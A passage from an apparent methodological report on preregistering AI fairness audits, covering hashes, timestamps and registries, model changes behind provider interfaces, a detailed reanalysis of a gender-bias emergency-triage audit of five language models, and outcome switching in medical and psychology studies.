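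Naboulsi's first draft of an amendment treated a positive difference as support for the hypothesis, a small one as inconclusive, and a negative one as evidence of a broader form of the same behavior, so no result could have counted against the hypothesis. Reviewers rejected the draft in two rounds, and the final version counts a difference of −5 points or lower as a loss. The first draft predated the main results, so its date in the table would not have revealed the problem. Readers can judge what happened only because Naboulsi described the rejected text.

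Other researchers sort their changes in similar ways. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that language models invent, has a log of 20 deviations. The researchers wrote 13 before they first checked whether the packages existed, and six more before they saw any result for the groups they were comparing. The last records a safety check made after the analysis. Xu and Chen use a column headed "Seen", with entries such as "no outputs", "counts only" and "all aggregates".

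Readers have to trust the people who make these statements, since someone can open a results file without recording it. To reduce this problem, Xu and Chen tried to log each contact with their held-out test material before it happened. They missed an AI-assisted review of a draft and added it later, marked as late. A stronger safeguard is to let someone else keep the results, as the colleague with the group labels does in the warehouse audit.

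### Hashes, registries, timestamps and version histories

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different one. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If an auditor publishes the hash of a plan today and the plan itself next month, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan has not changed.

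One hash can cover many files if it is the hash of a protocol that lists each file's own hash. The protocol for *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) lists the hash of every frozen file. If any of those files changed, its hash would no longer match the one listed, and editing the protocol to match would change the protocol's own hash. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives the hashes of its input tables and packaged software next to the results, so readers can confirm that the figures came from the frozen versions.

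A public registry such as OSF stores the plan and records when the author submitted it. The author cannot edit the plan afterwards, even while an embargo keeps it private.

To get a trusted timestamp, the auditor sends a file's hash to an independent timestamping authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock and signs the hash and time together with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The authority never sees the file, so the auditor can timestamp a confidential plan.

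Version-control software such as Git saves a project as a series of snapshots called commits. The hash of each commit depends on the files, the stated time and the hash of the commit before it, so altering an old commit changes the hashes of all the later ones. But the stated time comes from the author's computer, and the author can set it to anything. Until someone else has a copy, the author can rebuild the entire history with different dates. The history becomes much better evidence once the author uploads ("pushes") it to a hosting service that logs the time of arrival.

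| Record | What it proves | Whom the reader has to trust about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The file has not changed since the auditor published the hash | The publisher of the hash, such as a journal or website |
| Public registry | This plan existed when the registry received it | The registry |
| Trusted timestamp | This file existed by the stated time | The timestamping authority |
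| Private version history | The saved versions form a consistent sequence | The auditor |
| Public history with an upload log | This version existed by the time of the upload | The hosting service |

None of these records proves that the plan was written before any results existed. An auditor can run the test on Monday, write a plan to fit the results, and register it on Wednesday with a genuine date. To rule this out, readers need separate evidence of the earliest time the results could have existed. This may come from a provider's bill or server log, or from the model's release date, as in Thomas and colleagues' test on the next language model.

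The records also do not prove that the auditor registered only one plan. An auditor could register a private plan for each of five measures and publish only one whose test gave the desired result, which would mislead readers as much as choosing the measure afterwards. The auditor can address this concern by sending the hash of a single plan to the vendor and the client before the first run.

### How the records of 2026 compare

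Xu and Chen registered four studies. For the first three, only their private repository records when they froze the plans. They published the plans and hashes with their paper, and they explain that a reader can use the hashes to check which file they froze, but not when. In general, if readers first see a plan and its hash in the same paper, a match shows little more than that the two belong together. Xu and Chen registered the fourth plan on OSF at 07:23 UTC on November 3, 2026, four minutes before committing it to their repository, so readers have an outside date for it.

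Other papers also disclose that they rely on timestamps they recorded themselves. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* calls its commit times "self-attested". The plan in *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, has a commit time two days before the pilot, but the paper asks readers to treat the registration as self-asserted until they can check the history in a public archive.

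*Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026), a study of training language models on contradictory examples, rates how strong the evidence is for the timing of each plan. It dates each plan from the first commit that contains the threshold, because someone could create a file early and add the threshold later. For two plans, the only evidence is the file's last-modified time, and the researchers overwrote one of those times when they later added the outcome to the file. For another check, the threshold and the answer entered the repository in the same commit, so readers can't tell which came first.

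Tan (2026) offers better evidence in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, which tests whether features that a neural network learns from borrowers' histories improve credit scores. For each registered design, the paper lists a public commit, the commit time and the upload time from the hosting service's own log. Four of the designs were as follows.

| Design | Commit, July 2026 (UTC) | Upload (UTC) | Delay |
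|---|---|---|---|
| Adding economic data to the model | 6th, 16:01 | 6th, 16:02 | 1 minute |
| Follow-on studies | 7th, 14:15 | 8th, 04:58 | 14 h 43 min |
| Replication on a second mortgage data set | 8th, 04:58 | 8th, 04:58 | Under a minute |
| Loans from the pandemic period | 10th, 19:10 | 11th, 16:45 | 21 h 35 min |

The long delays matter because Tan ran some of the follow-on analyses, and the main pandemic analyses, before uploading the plans for them. For those results, readers have to rely on the commit times, which came from Tan's computer. Tan discloses both cases and says that future work should use an external registry. In the pandemic plan, Tan had promised to register it on OSF, but dropped the registration before running anything. An auditor can avoid the problem by uploading the plan and confirming that it arrived before starting the first run.

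Tan's table also includes designs whose predictions failed. A public history that keeps the failures makes it less likely that the author tried many plans and showed only the successful ones.

Software can also enforce the order of events. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a program written to block publication of any result without an earlier registration, but the program was never connected. The paper calls the Git timestamp "a record, not a gate" and argues that nobody could revise a prediction after the outcome without leaving evidence, which is true only if someone else has a copy of the Git history.

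*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* used code that could collect or analyze data only if it ran, unmodified, from the frozen commit. The study also had two OSF registrations. The first, made before the pilot, fixed the data, the wording, the candidate settings and the rule for choosing among them. The second, made after the pilot but before the researchers saw any confirmatory response, fixed the chosen settings. This arrangement would suit a fairness audit in which the pilot decides between two measures, because readers could check the choice against a rule set before the pilot.

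### When the model changes behind the interface

A plan with an exact date is of limited use if nobody can tell which model the auditor tested. Companies usually access a commercial language model by sending requests to a named version through a provider's interface. The provider can change how that version runs, replace it or withdraw it.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, published in November 2026, Mika Facchini examined how long an audit of such a model stays accurate. Models from five providers read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Each test sent 216 founder profiles 25 times each, for 5,400 calls. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, all on the same pitch, and six in October 2026 on six different pitches.

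By September 2026, two of the four original models had been retired and a third was no longer available on the platform Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name. The table shows four of the nine effects Facchini measured for GPT-4.1, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

| Effect on GPT-4.1's investment | Sept. 2025 | Sept. 2026 | Oct. 2026 |
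|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test showed that the nine effects had changed over the year (p = 0.005). The saved prompt files from the two years are identical, so the prompts cannot explain the change. But the study used only 36 founder names, and when Facchini allowed for this and for the number of tests, no single effect had changed significantly. The table is therefore better evidence of a shift in the overall pattern than of any particular change, such as the disappearance of the advantage for French names. Facchini also can't say whether OpenAI replaced the model or only changed how it ran.

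The advantage for founders from elite universities, which Facchini doesn't claim is unfair, appeared in all 16 tests that used the original pitch, but its form could change from one model to its successor. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who had registered only this amount would have reported a large improvement.

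The 2025 test was originally meant to show whether founders' characteristics affect investment decisions. The three hypotheses about what persists and what changes took their current form only after the data from September 2025 and September 2026 had been collected. Facchini discloses this and describes the results as a check on whether the data fit the theory, not as a confirmatory test. The joint test on GPT-4.1 therefore calls for some caution, but the finding that three of the four models disappeared doesn't depend on any hypothesis.

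A fourth hypothesis predicted an advantage for elite universities in every combination of model and pitch in the October tests. Facchini specified this direction in a plan dated October 18, 2026, before that round began. The plan was a local file, not a public registration, and Facchini amended it once after collecting the data. The advantage was significant in 34 of 36 combinations on the planned measure and in 33 under a revised analysis, so the prediction failed in both cases.

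Facchini also read the providers' documents and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, the provider had promised six months and gave three. (OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.) Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the replies would not have known.

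An auditor should therefore save the requested model name, the name in the reply, the time and the settings for every call. Facchini did not save the names in the replies in 2025. For three models, the providers' bills roughly matched the number of tokens (pieces of text) sent, but there was no surviving bill for GPT-4.1. Saving names is not enough either. The elite-university advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, although with only one repeat Facchini can't tell whether this was a real change or noise. Regularly resending a small, fixed set of prompts would help.

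Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a provider announces a model retirement or redirect, or when the technical details in the replies change. An annual audit under New York's law could describe a model that its provider replaced months ago.

Auditors who can download a model can more easily keep a record that outsiders can check. Naboulsi used models with public weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) and recorded the exact version of each. Reproducing every reply may also require knowing the hardware. When Xu and Chen ran one model on a different graphics processor, 58 percent of its outputs changed, but the verdicts did not.

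### What has to stay secret

Publishing everything would make a trail easiest to check, but developers may then train on the test questions, deliberately or not, and the questions would stop measuring what they used to in later audits. Naboulsi therefore published the code and results but only two sets of 50 questions out of the 900. Models sometimes repeat a question in their answer, so Naboulsi also masked any run of 40 or more characters that matched a withheld question. The main analyses use only the length of each reply, so they give the same results on the masked files.

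The public repository also starts with a new commit history, because the old one contains the questions. Reviewers can request the old history, but other readers can't see the commits that Naboulsi cites as evidence for the order of events. They can still see the date of the OSF registration.

Publishing a file's hash instead of the file keeps the contents secret only if nobody can guess them. Xu and Chen accidentally uploaded a list of hashes to an AI service, and the hashed requests included the correct answers. Anyone who knew the rest of a request could have tried each possible answer until the hash matched. Xu and Chen therefore excluded seven test cases from the analysis, although they had no evidence that anyone had tried this. The same attack works on personal data, because there are only a billion nine-digit identity numbers and a computer can quickly hash them all. An auditor can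 prevent it by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping that string secret until the file can be published. If the auditor loses the string, nobody will be able to verify the hash.

Hiring audits often use real applications, which the auditor usually can't publish. Removing the names may not protect people whose work history identifies them. Xu and Chen faced a milder version of this problem. The prediction site Manifold let them use its questions on condition that they publish no personal information or question text. They released only summary results for those questions, so outsiders can't recalculate the figures from individual answers.

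Keeping the plan secret until the test is over stops the vendor from preparing for the test, but also makes it easier for the auditor to abandon an inconvenient plan unnoticed. The auditor should therefore publish the plan's hash immediately and commit to a date for releasing the plan, whatever the result.

A vendor may say that its prompts and scoring code are trade secrets. That can justify withholding those files, but not the measure, groups, threshold, sample size or amendments, which reveal very little about how a product works. An independent reviewer can inspect the withheld files under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that they match the published hashes. The public then has to trust the reviewer, so the report should disclose who chose and paid them.

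## A worked case: an audit of gender bias in emergency triage

In EQUITRIAGE, a triage audit published in May 2026, Young and Matthews revised a criterion after a pilot, disclosed the change, and printed enough figures for readers to apply the revised criterion to every model. Applying it gives a somewhat different verdict from theirs. It also reveals a problem with the flip rate that would have existed without any revision.

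### The design

Many American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs resuscitation) to level 5 (non-urgent). Young and Matthews turned the records of 9,368 real visits to one Boston hospital into short descriptions, each with a complaint, vital signs, medications, age and gender. The records contain no names, so Young and Matthews added a first name to fit each patient's gender and race. For 9,346 of the descriptions, they wrote a second version with the other gender and a new name from the same racial group. Keisha, a 59-year-old woman with abdominal pain, became DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same pain and blood pressure. The remaining 22 patients had complaints such as pregnancy or testicular pain, for which swapping the gender makes no sense.

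Five language models from five companies received all 18,714 descriptions under each of four prompts, with random sampling turned off:

- **Baseline:** asks for a level and a brief justification.
- **Chain-of-thought:** asks the model to reason step by step first.
- **Debiased:** tells the model to ignore age, gender, race and name.
- **Blind:** removes the name, age and gender from the description.

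That makes 374,280 requests, and all but five gave a usable answer, for a total of 374,275 evaluations.

Young and Matthews balanced the sample across urgency levels and eight kinds of complaint. Level 1 patients make up 16.8 percent of the sample but only 5.9 percent of the hospital's visits. The results therefore don't estimate how often a model would treat women differently in a working emergency department.

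### The hypotheses and thresholds

The audit has four hypotheses. In substance, they are:

- **H1:** Swapping the patient's gender changes the urgency level in more than 5 percent of pairs.
- **H2:** The bias is strongest for chest pain and psychiatric complaints.
- **H3:** This one concerns the effect of chain-of-thought prompting.
- **H4:** A change to the prompt can reduce bias without much loss of accuracy.

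Young and Matthews also list five registered measures. In the table, "undertriage" means that the model chose a less urgent level than the hospital staff did, and the undertriage gap is the difference in undertriage rates between women and men.

| Measure | Acceptable | Concerning | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference (levels 1 and 2) | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | Above 0.20 |
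| Equalized odds gap | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | – |
| Calibration gap | Below 0.03 | – | – |
| Counterfactual flip rate | Below 0.05 ("noise") | 0.05 to 0.15 | Above 0.15 ("systematic") |
| Undertriage gap | Below 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.08 | – |

The scale has a hole in it, since a parity difference of 0.15 has no label.

Much of the paper's argument rests on a sixth measure, the female-to-male undertriage ratio, which is not on the registered list. It is the number of pairs in which the woman gets the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man does. A ratio above 1 means women fare worse.

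### What the models did

The table gives the results under the baseline prompt. The net effect is the share of pairs that went against one gender minus the share that went against the other. It equals the flip rate multiplied by (R − 1)/(R + 1), where R is the undertriage ratio.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio (95% interval) | Net effect | Parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | 1.7 points against women | 0.021 |
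| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 1.8 points against men | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | 4.4 points against women | 0.024 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | 0.5 points against men | 0.002 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | 0.5 points against women | 0.004 |

All five flip rates exceed 5 percent, so Young and Matthews report H1 as confirmed. They conclude that every model shows systematic gender sensitivity, but on their registered scale only Nemotron's flip rate counts as "systematic". The other four fall in the "concerning" band.

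They group Gemini with DeepSeek as models that undertriage women, and describe Nemotron's bias against men as weak. But the net effects for Gemini and Nemotron are about the same size. Nemotron's ratio looks closer to 1 because the model changes its answer so often in both directions.

Young and Matthews call H2 partially supported, because it held for chest pain but not for psychiatric complaints. Among DeepSeek's chest pain cases, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10, a ratio of 9.10. Gemini's ratio was 4.83. For psychiatric complaints, the ratios were only 1.45 and 1.20, well below those of the strongest categories.

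Young and Matthews call H3 partially supported at the end of the results section, but write in the discussion that it "was not supported in its original formulation". They measured accuracy as agreement with hospital staff, using weighted kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered κ for every model. Gemini's fell from 0.598 to 0.006 because the model put 93 percent of patients at level 1. The flip rate rose in the other four models, by 3 to 37 points according to the discussion, but by 20 to 46 points according to the results table.

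### The case for the revision and the case against it

Young and Matthews replaced the criterion for H4 after the pilot, because Gemini and Nemotron were already below the 0.05 limit on the demographic parity difference. Under the new criterion, a change to the prompt succeeds if it lowers the flip rate or moves the undertriage ratio closer to 1, provided that κ falls by no more than 0.05. They revised the criterion before running DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano.

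If the original rule was that a prompt should bring the parity difference below 0.05, there was good reason to replace it, whatever the auditor hoped to find. The baseline difference was already below 0.05, so the rule could not show whether a prompt helped. The later models behaved the same way. The largest of the five baseline parity differences is 0.024, while the flip rates run from 9.9 to 43.8 percent.

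The two measures differ because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the parity difference, and a change from level 3 to level 4 doesn't affect it.

The parity difference was still sensitive enough to detect bias. DeepSeek changed its answer in 12 percent of 9,346 pairs, so the standard error of its parity difference can be no larger than √(0.12/9,346), or 0.0036. Its parity difference of 0.024 is more than six times that. Under chain-of-thought prompting, DeepSeek's parity difference rose to 0.075, which exceeded the limit. Every baseline passed because the limit was set at 0.05. Young and Matthews could have kept the measure and tested whether a prompt reduced the difference. With the same limit on accuracy, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1-Nano would have met that version of the rule. It may have been the original version, but readers can't tell because the paper doesn't quote the old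 wording.

It also matters what Young and Matthews had seen when they chose the replacement. Their discussion mentions a contrast between group parity and flips "observed in the two-model pilot", so they knew that the new measure gave much larger values than the old one. They do not say whether the pilot included the debiased and blind prompts. If it did, they may have known that blinding cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7 to 0.5 percent, and therefore that a criterion based on flips would be met in one case.

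The auditors' approach after the pilot came closest to testing the new criterion on fresh data, and they still reported the old measure for every model. The data were only partly fresh because the three new models received the same patients as the pilot models. The revised criterion also covers Gemini and Nemotron, whose results prompted it, so any verdict on H4 for those two models is exploratory.

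### Applying the revised rule literally

The rule is specific enough that a reader can apply it to the published figures. Two of the four prompts, debiased and blind, are meant to reduce bias.

| Model | Prompt | Flip rate | Ratio | Change in κ | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Debiased | 11.7% to 11.7% | 1.34 to 1.10 | +0.003 | Yes |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Blind | 11.7% to 0.5% | 1.34 to 1.22 | −0.014 | Yes |
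| Nemotron-3-Super | Debiased | 43.8% to 48.9% | 0.92 to 0.96 | −0.064 | No |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Blind | 43.8% to 63.5% | 0.92 to 0.99 | −0.228 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Debiased | 12.0% to 11.3% | 2.15 to 2.12 | −0.025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Blind | 12.0% to 11.9% | 2.15 to 1.00 | −0.089 | No |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Debiased | 12.7% to 34.3% | 0.92 to 1.05 | −0.065 | No |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Blind | 12.7% to 13.5% | 0.92 to 0.93 | −0.040 | Yes |
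| GPT-4.1-Nano | Debiased | 9.9% to 38.1% | 1.11 to 0.80 | −0.041 | No |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | Blind | 9.9% to 4.8% | 1.11 to 0.99 | −0.041 | Yes |

Four of the five models pass with at least one prompt, but two of the passes mean very little. Mistral passes because its ratio moved from 0.92 to 0.93 under the blind prompt, while its flip rate went up. DeepSeek passes under the debiased prompt, with changes well within the margin of error (the 95 percent interval for its ratio went from 1.90–2.44 to 1.87–2.42). Its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 under the blind prompt, but that result doesn't count because κ fell by 0.089. Of the three models that Young and Matthews had not run when they revised the rule, only GPT-4.1-Nano passes clearly.

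The rule is so easy to pass because it sets no minimum improvement and requires no significance test. Suppose that neither prompt has any real effect on a model. Chance alone will lower the flip rate about half the time, and move the ratio closer to 1 about half the time. With two prompts and two measures, and treating the four comparisons as independent, the probability of at least one apparent improvement is

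1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94

if accuracy holds up. The discussion describes H4 as supported in the sense that at least one prompt helped at least one model on at least one measure. With five models, that allows 20 chances to succeed, and a set of useless prompts would almost certainly manage it.

Young and Matthews judge individual models more strictly than their rule does. They report H4 as supported for Gemini and partially supported for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1-Nano, and they don't count Mistral at all. These verdicts are sensible given the numbers, but the rule doesn't include a "partially supported" outcome. Oddly, GPT-4.1-Nano gets the same grade as DeepSeek even though it improved on both measures within the accuracy limit. In effect, Young and Matthews decided how large an improvement had to be after seeing the results, when a registered threshold should have settled this in advance.

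They also describe a third remedy but report no results for it. The system would rate both versions of a patient and use the mode (the more common answer). If the two answers differ, there is no mode. Also, any rule that gives both versions the same final level makes the flip rate zero by construction.

### What a 5 percent noise threshold can show

H1 assumes that a model's answers change by chance in fewer than 5 percent of pairs. Young and Matthews chose that figure before running anything, so their results couldn't have influenced the choice, but the figure could still be wrong.

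Young and Matthews checked for noise in one model, Gemini, by sending it 500 descriptions twice. Of the 499 usable pairs of answers, 2 differed (0.4 percent). *Instability Floors* lists the triage audit among those without a measured floor, even though this retest is a real check on noise. The retest used a different hosting service from the main Gemini run, and Young and Matthews left retesting the other four models for future work.

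Gemini's result doesn't generalize to the other models. *Instability Floors* tested six models with default sampling and found that identical runs disagreed at rates from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, which neither model size nor vendor predicted. Turning off random sampling doesn't always remove this noise. With it off, identical runs of one hosted model still disagreed in 2.3 percent of comparisons.

Young and Matthews' own experiments suggest that DeepSeek's noise rate is well above 5 percent. In one, they changed only the patient's name, replacing it with another from the same gender and racial group (for example, Keisha with Aaliyah). DeepSeek's answer changed in 9.9 percent of cases, compared with 12.0 percent when they swapped both name and gender. Most of what H1 counts as gender sensitivity in DeepSeek therefore appears even when the gender stays the same.

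The blind prompt gives a second estimate of the noise for every model, although Young and Matthews don't present it that way. The two versions of a patient differ only in name and gender. The blind prompt removes the name, age and gender and turns every pronoun into "they", so the two versions should be the same text, and any flip that remains is random variation in the model's answers. The results fit this reading well. Gemini's blinded flip rate, 0.5 percent, almost matches its retest rate. In all five models, the 95 percent interval for the blinded ratio includes 1, as expected if chance alone decides which version gets the less urgent level.

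On that reading, DeepSeek gives different answers to identical text 11.9 percent of the time, Mistral 13.5 percent and Nemotron 63.5 percent. Their flip rates for the full swap were similar or lower, at 12.0, 12.7 and 43.8 percent, so they provide no evidence that these three models are sensitive to gender. The flip rates for Gemini (11.7 percent, against 0.5 percent for identical text) and GPT-4.1-Nano (9.9 against 4.8 percent) provide some evidence that those models respond to the name or the gender. Noise may differ between the blind and baseline prompts, so subtracting the noise rate from the flip rate would be unsafe.

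This also changes the meaning of H4. A pair of identical texts can't show gender bias, so blinding must bring the undertriage ratio to about 1 and the flip rate down to the level of random variation. DeepSeek's drop from 2.15 to 1.00 was therefore guaranteed. The only open question was how much the blind prompt would reduce accuracy, and part of that reduction comes from removing age, which is medically relevant.

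A model that always gives the same answer to the same text may still change its answer when the wording changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9 percent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. They argue that a gender swap also alters the wording, so auditors need to compare it with a harmless edit of about the same length. In their reanalysis of an earlier medical benchmark, only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect from gender or writing style than from a paraphrase. If each test used the 5 percent level, chance alone would produce about six. Their method did detect a clear gender effect when models guessed people's occupations from biographies,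 a task where there is good reason to expect bias.

Young and Matthews' swap of names within one gender is a good comparison of this kind, but they ran it on only two models and used it to work out how the bias arises, not to set the noise threshold. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a design with such checks in the main test. The researchers used two names for each group to separate the effect of a particular name from that of the group. They also gave both members of each pair the same random seed, and reported the noise and the smallest detectable effect next to every estimate.

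### Checking the record

Young and Matthews write that they fixed the thresholds, H1 to H3 and the main analysis plan before evaluating any model. The paper contains no link to a registry and no date for the plan, so readers have only the authors' word for this. Young and Matthews explain why they made the revision and where it fell in the order of events, but they omit most of what a good amendment entry would contain, including the old text, the date and a list of the pilot results they had seen. The paper doesn't give the size of the pilot or say whether the final results include its answers.

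The pilot may have been larger than described. An appendix on computing costs lists 446,773 valid records, including some from a pilot run of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Subtracting the 374,275 main evaluations, the 56,076 answers from the experiments on names and gender, and about 1,000 from the retest leaves roughly 15,400 records, about four-fifths of the 18,714 in a complete baseline run. The paper gives neither the results of this pilot nor the reason for using DeepSeek-V3.1 instead. If the run came before the revision, Young and Matthews had already seen how a model closely related to one of their three "new" models behaved.

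A reader who compares the registered measures with the results will find other gaps:

- The text gives no values for the equalized odds gap or the undertriage gap, which are two of the five registered measures.
- One section calls the demographic parity difference the primary metric. The next calls it secondary to the analysis of pairs.
- The calibration threshold is in the methods section but missing from the appendix table of registered thresholds.
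- The section on preregistration states that the code is available. The statement on data and code promises it "upon publication".

None of this suggests bad faith, since the paper reports the revision in bold type. The two missing measures matter most. If the equalized odds gap was below 0.05 for every model, the models would be acceptable on three of the five registered measures (parity, calibration and equalized odds), and the paper's emphasis on flips would look more like a choice. If the gap was above 0.05, the case against the models would be stronger than the one Young and Matthews made. Readers can't tell which, though Young and Matthews could calculate the gap without new data.

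### Which findings stand

The best-supported finding is that DeepSeek gave women less urgent levels than men with the same symptoms. Based on the flip rate and the ratio, the woman got the less urgent level in about 765 pairs and the man in about 355. If the flips were noise, each would be equally likely to go either way, and this split is about 12 standard deviations from even. Young and Matthews hadn't registered the ratio as a measure, but no plausible number of unreported measures could explain a result that strong. The same calculation gives 4.8 standard deviations for Gemini, which is also hard to dismiss, and about 2.7 for Nemotron, which is borderline after correcting for testing five models.

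A small shift in a model's tendencies barely changes the number of flips, so their direction can be this clear even when the flip rate is no higher than the noise. *Instability Floors* therefore recommends testing direction separately and warns that a flip rate within the noise is not evidence of fairness.

DeepSeek's chest pain result is similarly strong, and it has the advantage that H2 predicted it. However, when two levels differed, the audit doesn't establish which was correct. Young and Matthews say that they counted disagreements between versions of a patient and did not estimate clinical harm.

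H1 holds numerically, since every flip rate exceeds 5 percent, but for three of the models this provides no evidence about gender. H4 has one clear success among the models that were new at the time of the revision, which came from the blind prompt. This is evidence that GPT-4.1-Nano had been responding to names or gender.

Young and Matthews also highlight that DeepSeek, the most biased model by direction, had one of the two smallest calibration gaps, at 0.013. They conclude that an audit of calibration alone would have missed the bias. This is possible in principle, because fairness measures can conflict, but the figure may be weak evidence for it. They compared admission rates for "female and male vignettes". If that includes both versions of each patient, the two groups contain almost exactly the same people with the same outcomes, and 88 percent of them got the same level in both versions.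 The calibration gap would then almost have to be small.

Their explanations of how the bias arises are less secure. In Gemini, swapping only the gender changed 19.2 percent of answers and swapping only the name changed 18.5 percent, compared with 11.7 percent for swapping both. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when name and gender match. But they ran the single swaps on a different hosting service from the main test and compared the results with the main test's answers to the original descriptions, so part of the difference may come from the change of service.

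For DeepSeek, they argue that age carries some of the bias, because the ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and gender but kept the age, and 1.00 when they removed all three. But they got 1.00 by comparing two blinded versions, and 1.25 by comparing a blinded version with the original, which still contained the patient's name and gender. The remaining bias could therefore come from the gender in the original. A fair test of the role of age would need the same comparison in both cases.

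The finding on age groups is exploratory, because none of the four hypotheses covers it. Gemini's undertriage ratio rose from 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 for those 65 and over, and GPT-4.1-Nano's rose from 0.80 to 1.68. Young and Matthews point out that this reverses a well-known pattern in heart attack care, where young women do worst compared with men of the same age. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, tested three other models on a single set of symptoms, including headache and blurred vision, and found a gender disparity in triage that affected young women. In the youngest group of the triage audit, the ratios for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano were below 1, so the man got the less urgent level more often. The studies used different models and complaints and don't directly contradict each other, but an auditor who wants to rely on the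 age pattern should register it and test it on new patients.

In September 2026, *Instability Floors* still cited the May preprint of the triage audit. A revised version could fill several of the gaps, such as the original wording of H4, the pilot results and the two missing measures, from files the authors presumably have. Measuring the noise in the four models without a retest would require new runs. Sending 500 of the baseline descriptions twice to each model would take 4,000 requests, about 1 percent of the original total. For a model with a noise rate near 12 percent, that would measure the rate to within about 3 percentage points.

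## How well registration has worked in practice

Young and Matthews reported no values for two of the five measures they had registered. Medical research often has the same problem, although many countries legally require researchers to register clinical trials and specify the outcomes in advance. Teams in medicine and psychology have checked published studies against their plans, and economists have looked for signs of selective reporting in registered work. In AI, a few evaluations from 2026 list their own deviations from their plans, so readers can see how much disclosure helps them correct for those deviations.

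### Switched outcomes in medical trials

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every outcome they specified in advance and declare any changes. The team looked in each published report for the outcomes listed in a protocol written before the trial began, or in the registry if there was no such protocol. Two researchers checked each trial and a senior colleague repeated the work. They did not penalize changes that the authors had declared.

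Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 percent) broke the guideline. The reports correctly presented 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
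|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but published none of the letters. It told the team that it used its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted, and the *BMJ* published its two letters only as online comments. Registration made it possible to find the discrepancies, but most readers of these journals would not have heard about them.

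Finding them also took between one and seven hours per trial. An outsider checking a fairness audit faces similar work, which nobody is paid to do.

The project did not measure how often a switch changed a trial's conclusion. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favored statistically significant outcomes in about half of the trials examined, so not every switch is an attempt to improve the result. The team held itself to the same standard and disclosed that it had added two outcomes after its own study ended. It also put its coding sheets online, and feedback on them revealed two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded.

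### Undisclosed changes in psychology

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. To earn the badge, authors had to declare that a permanent public plan existed, but nobody reviewed the plan. The 23 articles had 38 plans. The team set aside four because it was unclear which document was the final plan, and another seven because they lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis.

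That left 27 studies. Two followed their plans throughout, one disclosed all its deviations, and 24 had at least one deviation that they did not fully disclose. Most of the deviations concerned three parts of the plan.

| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed every deviation | Studies with an undisclosed deviation |
|---|---|---|
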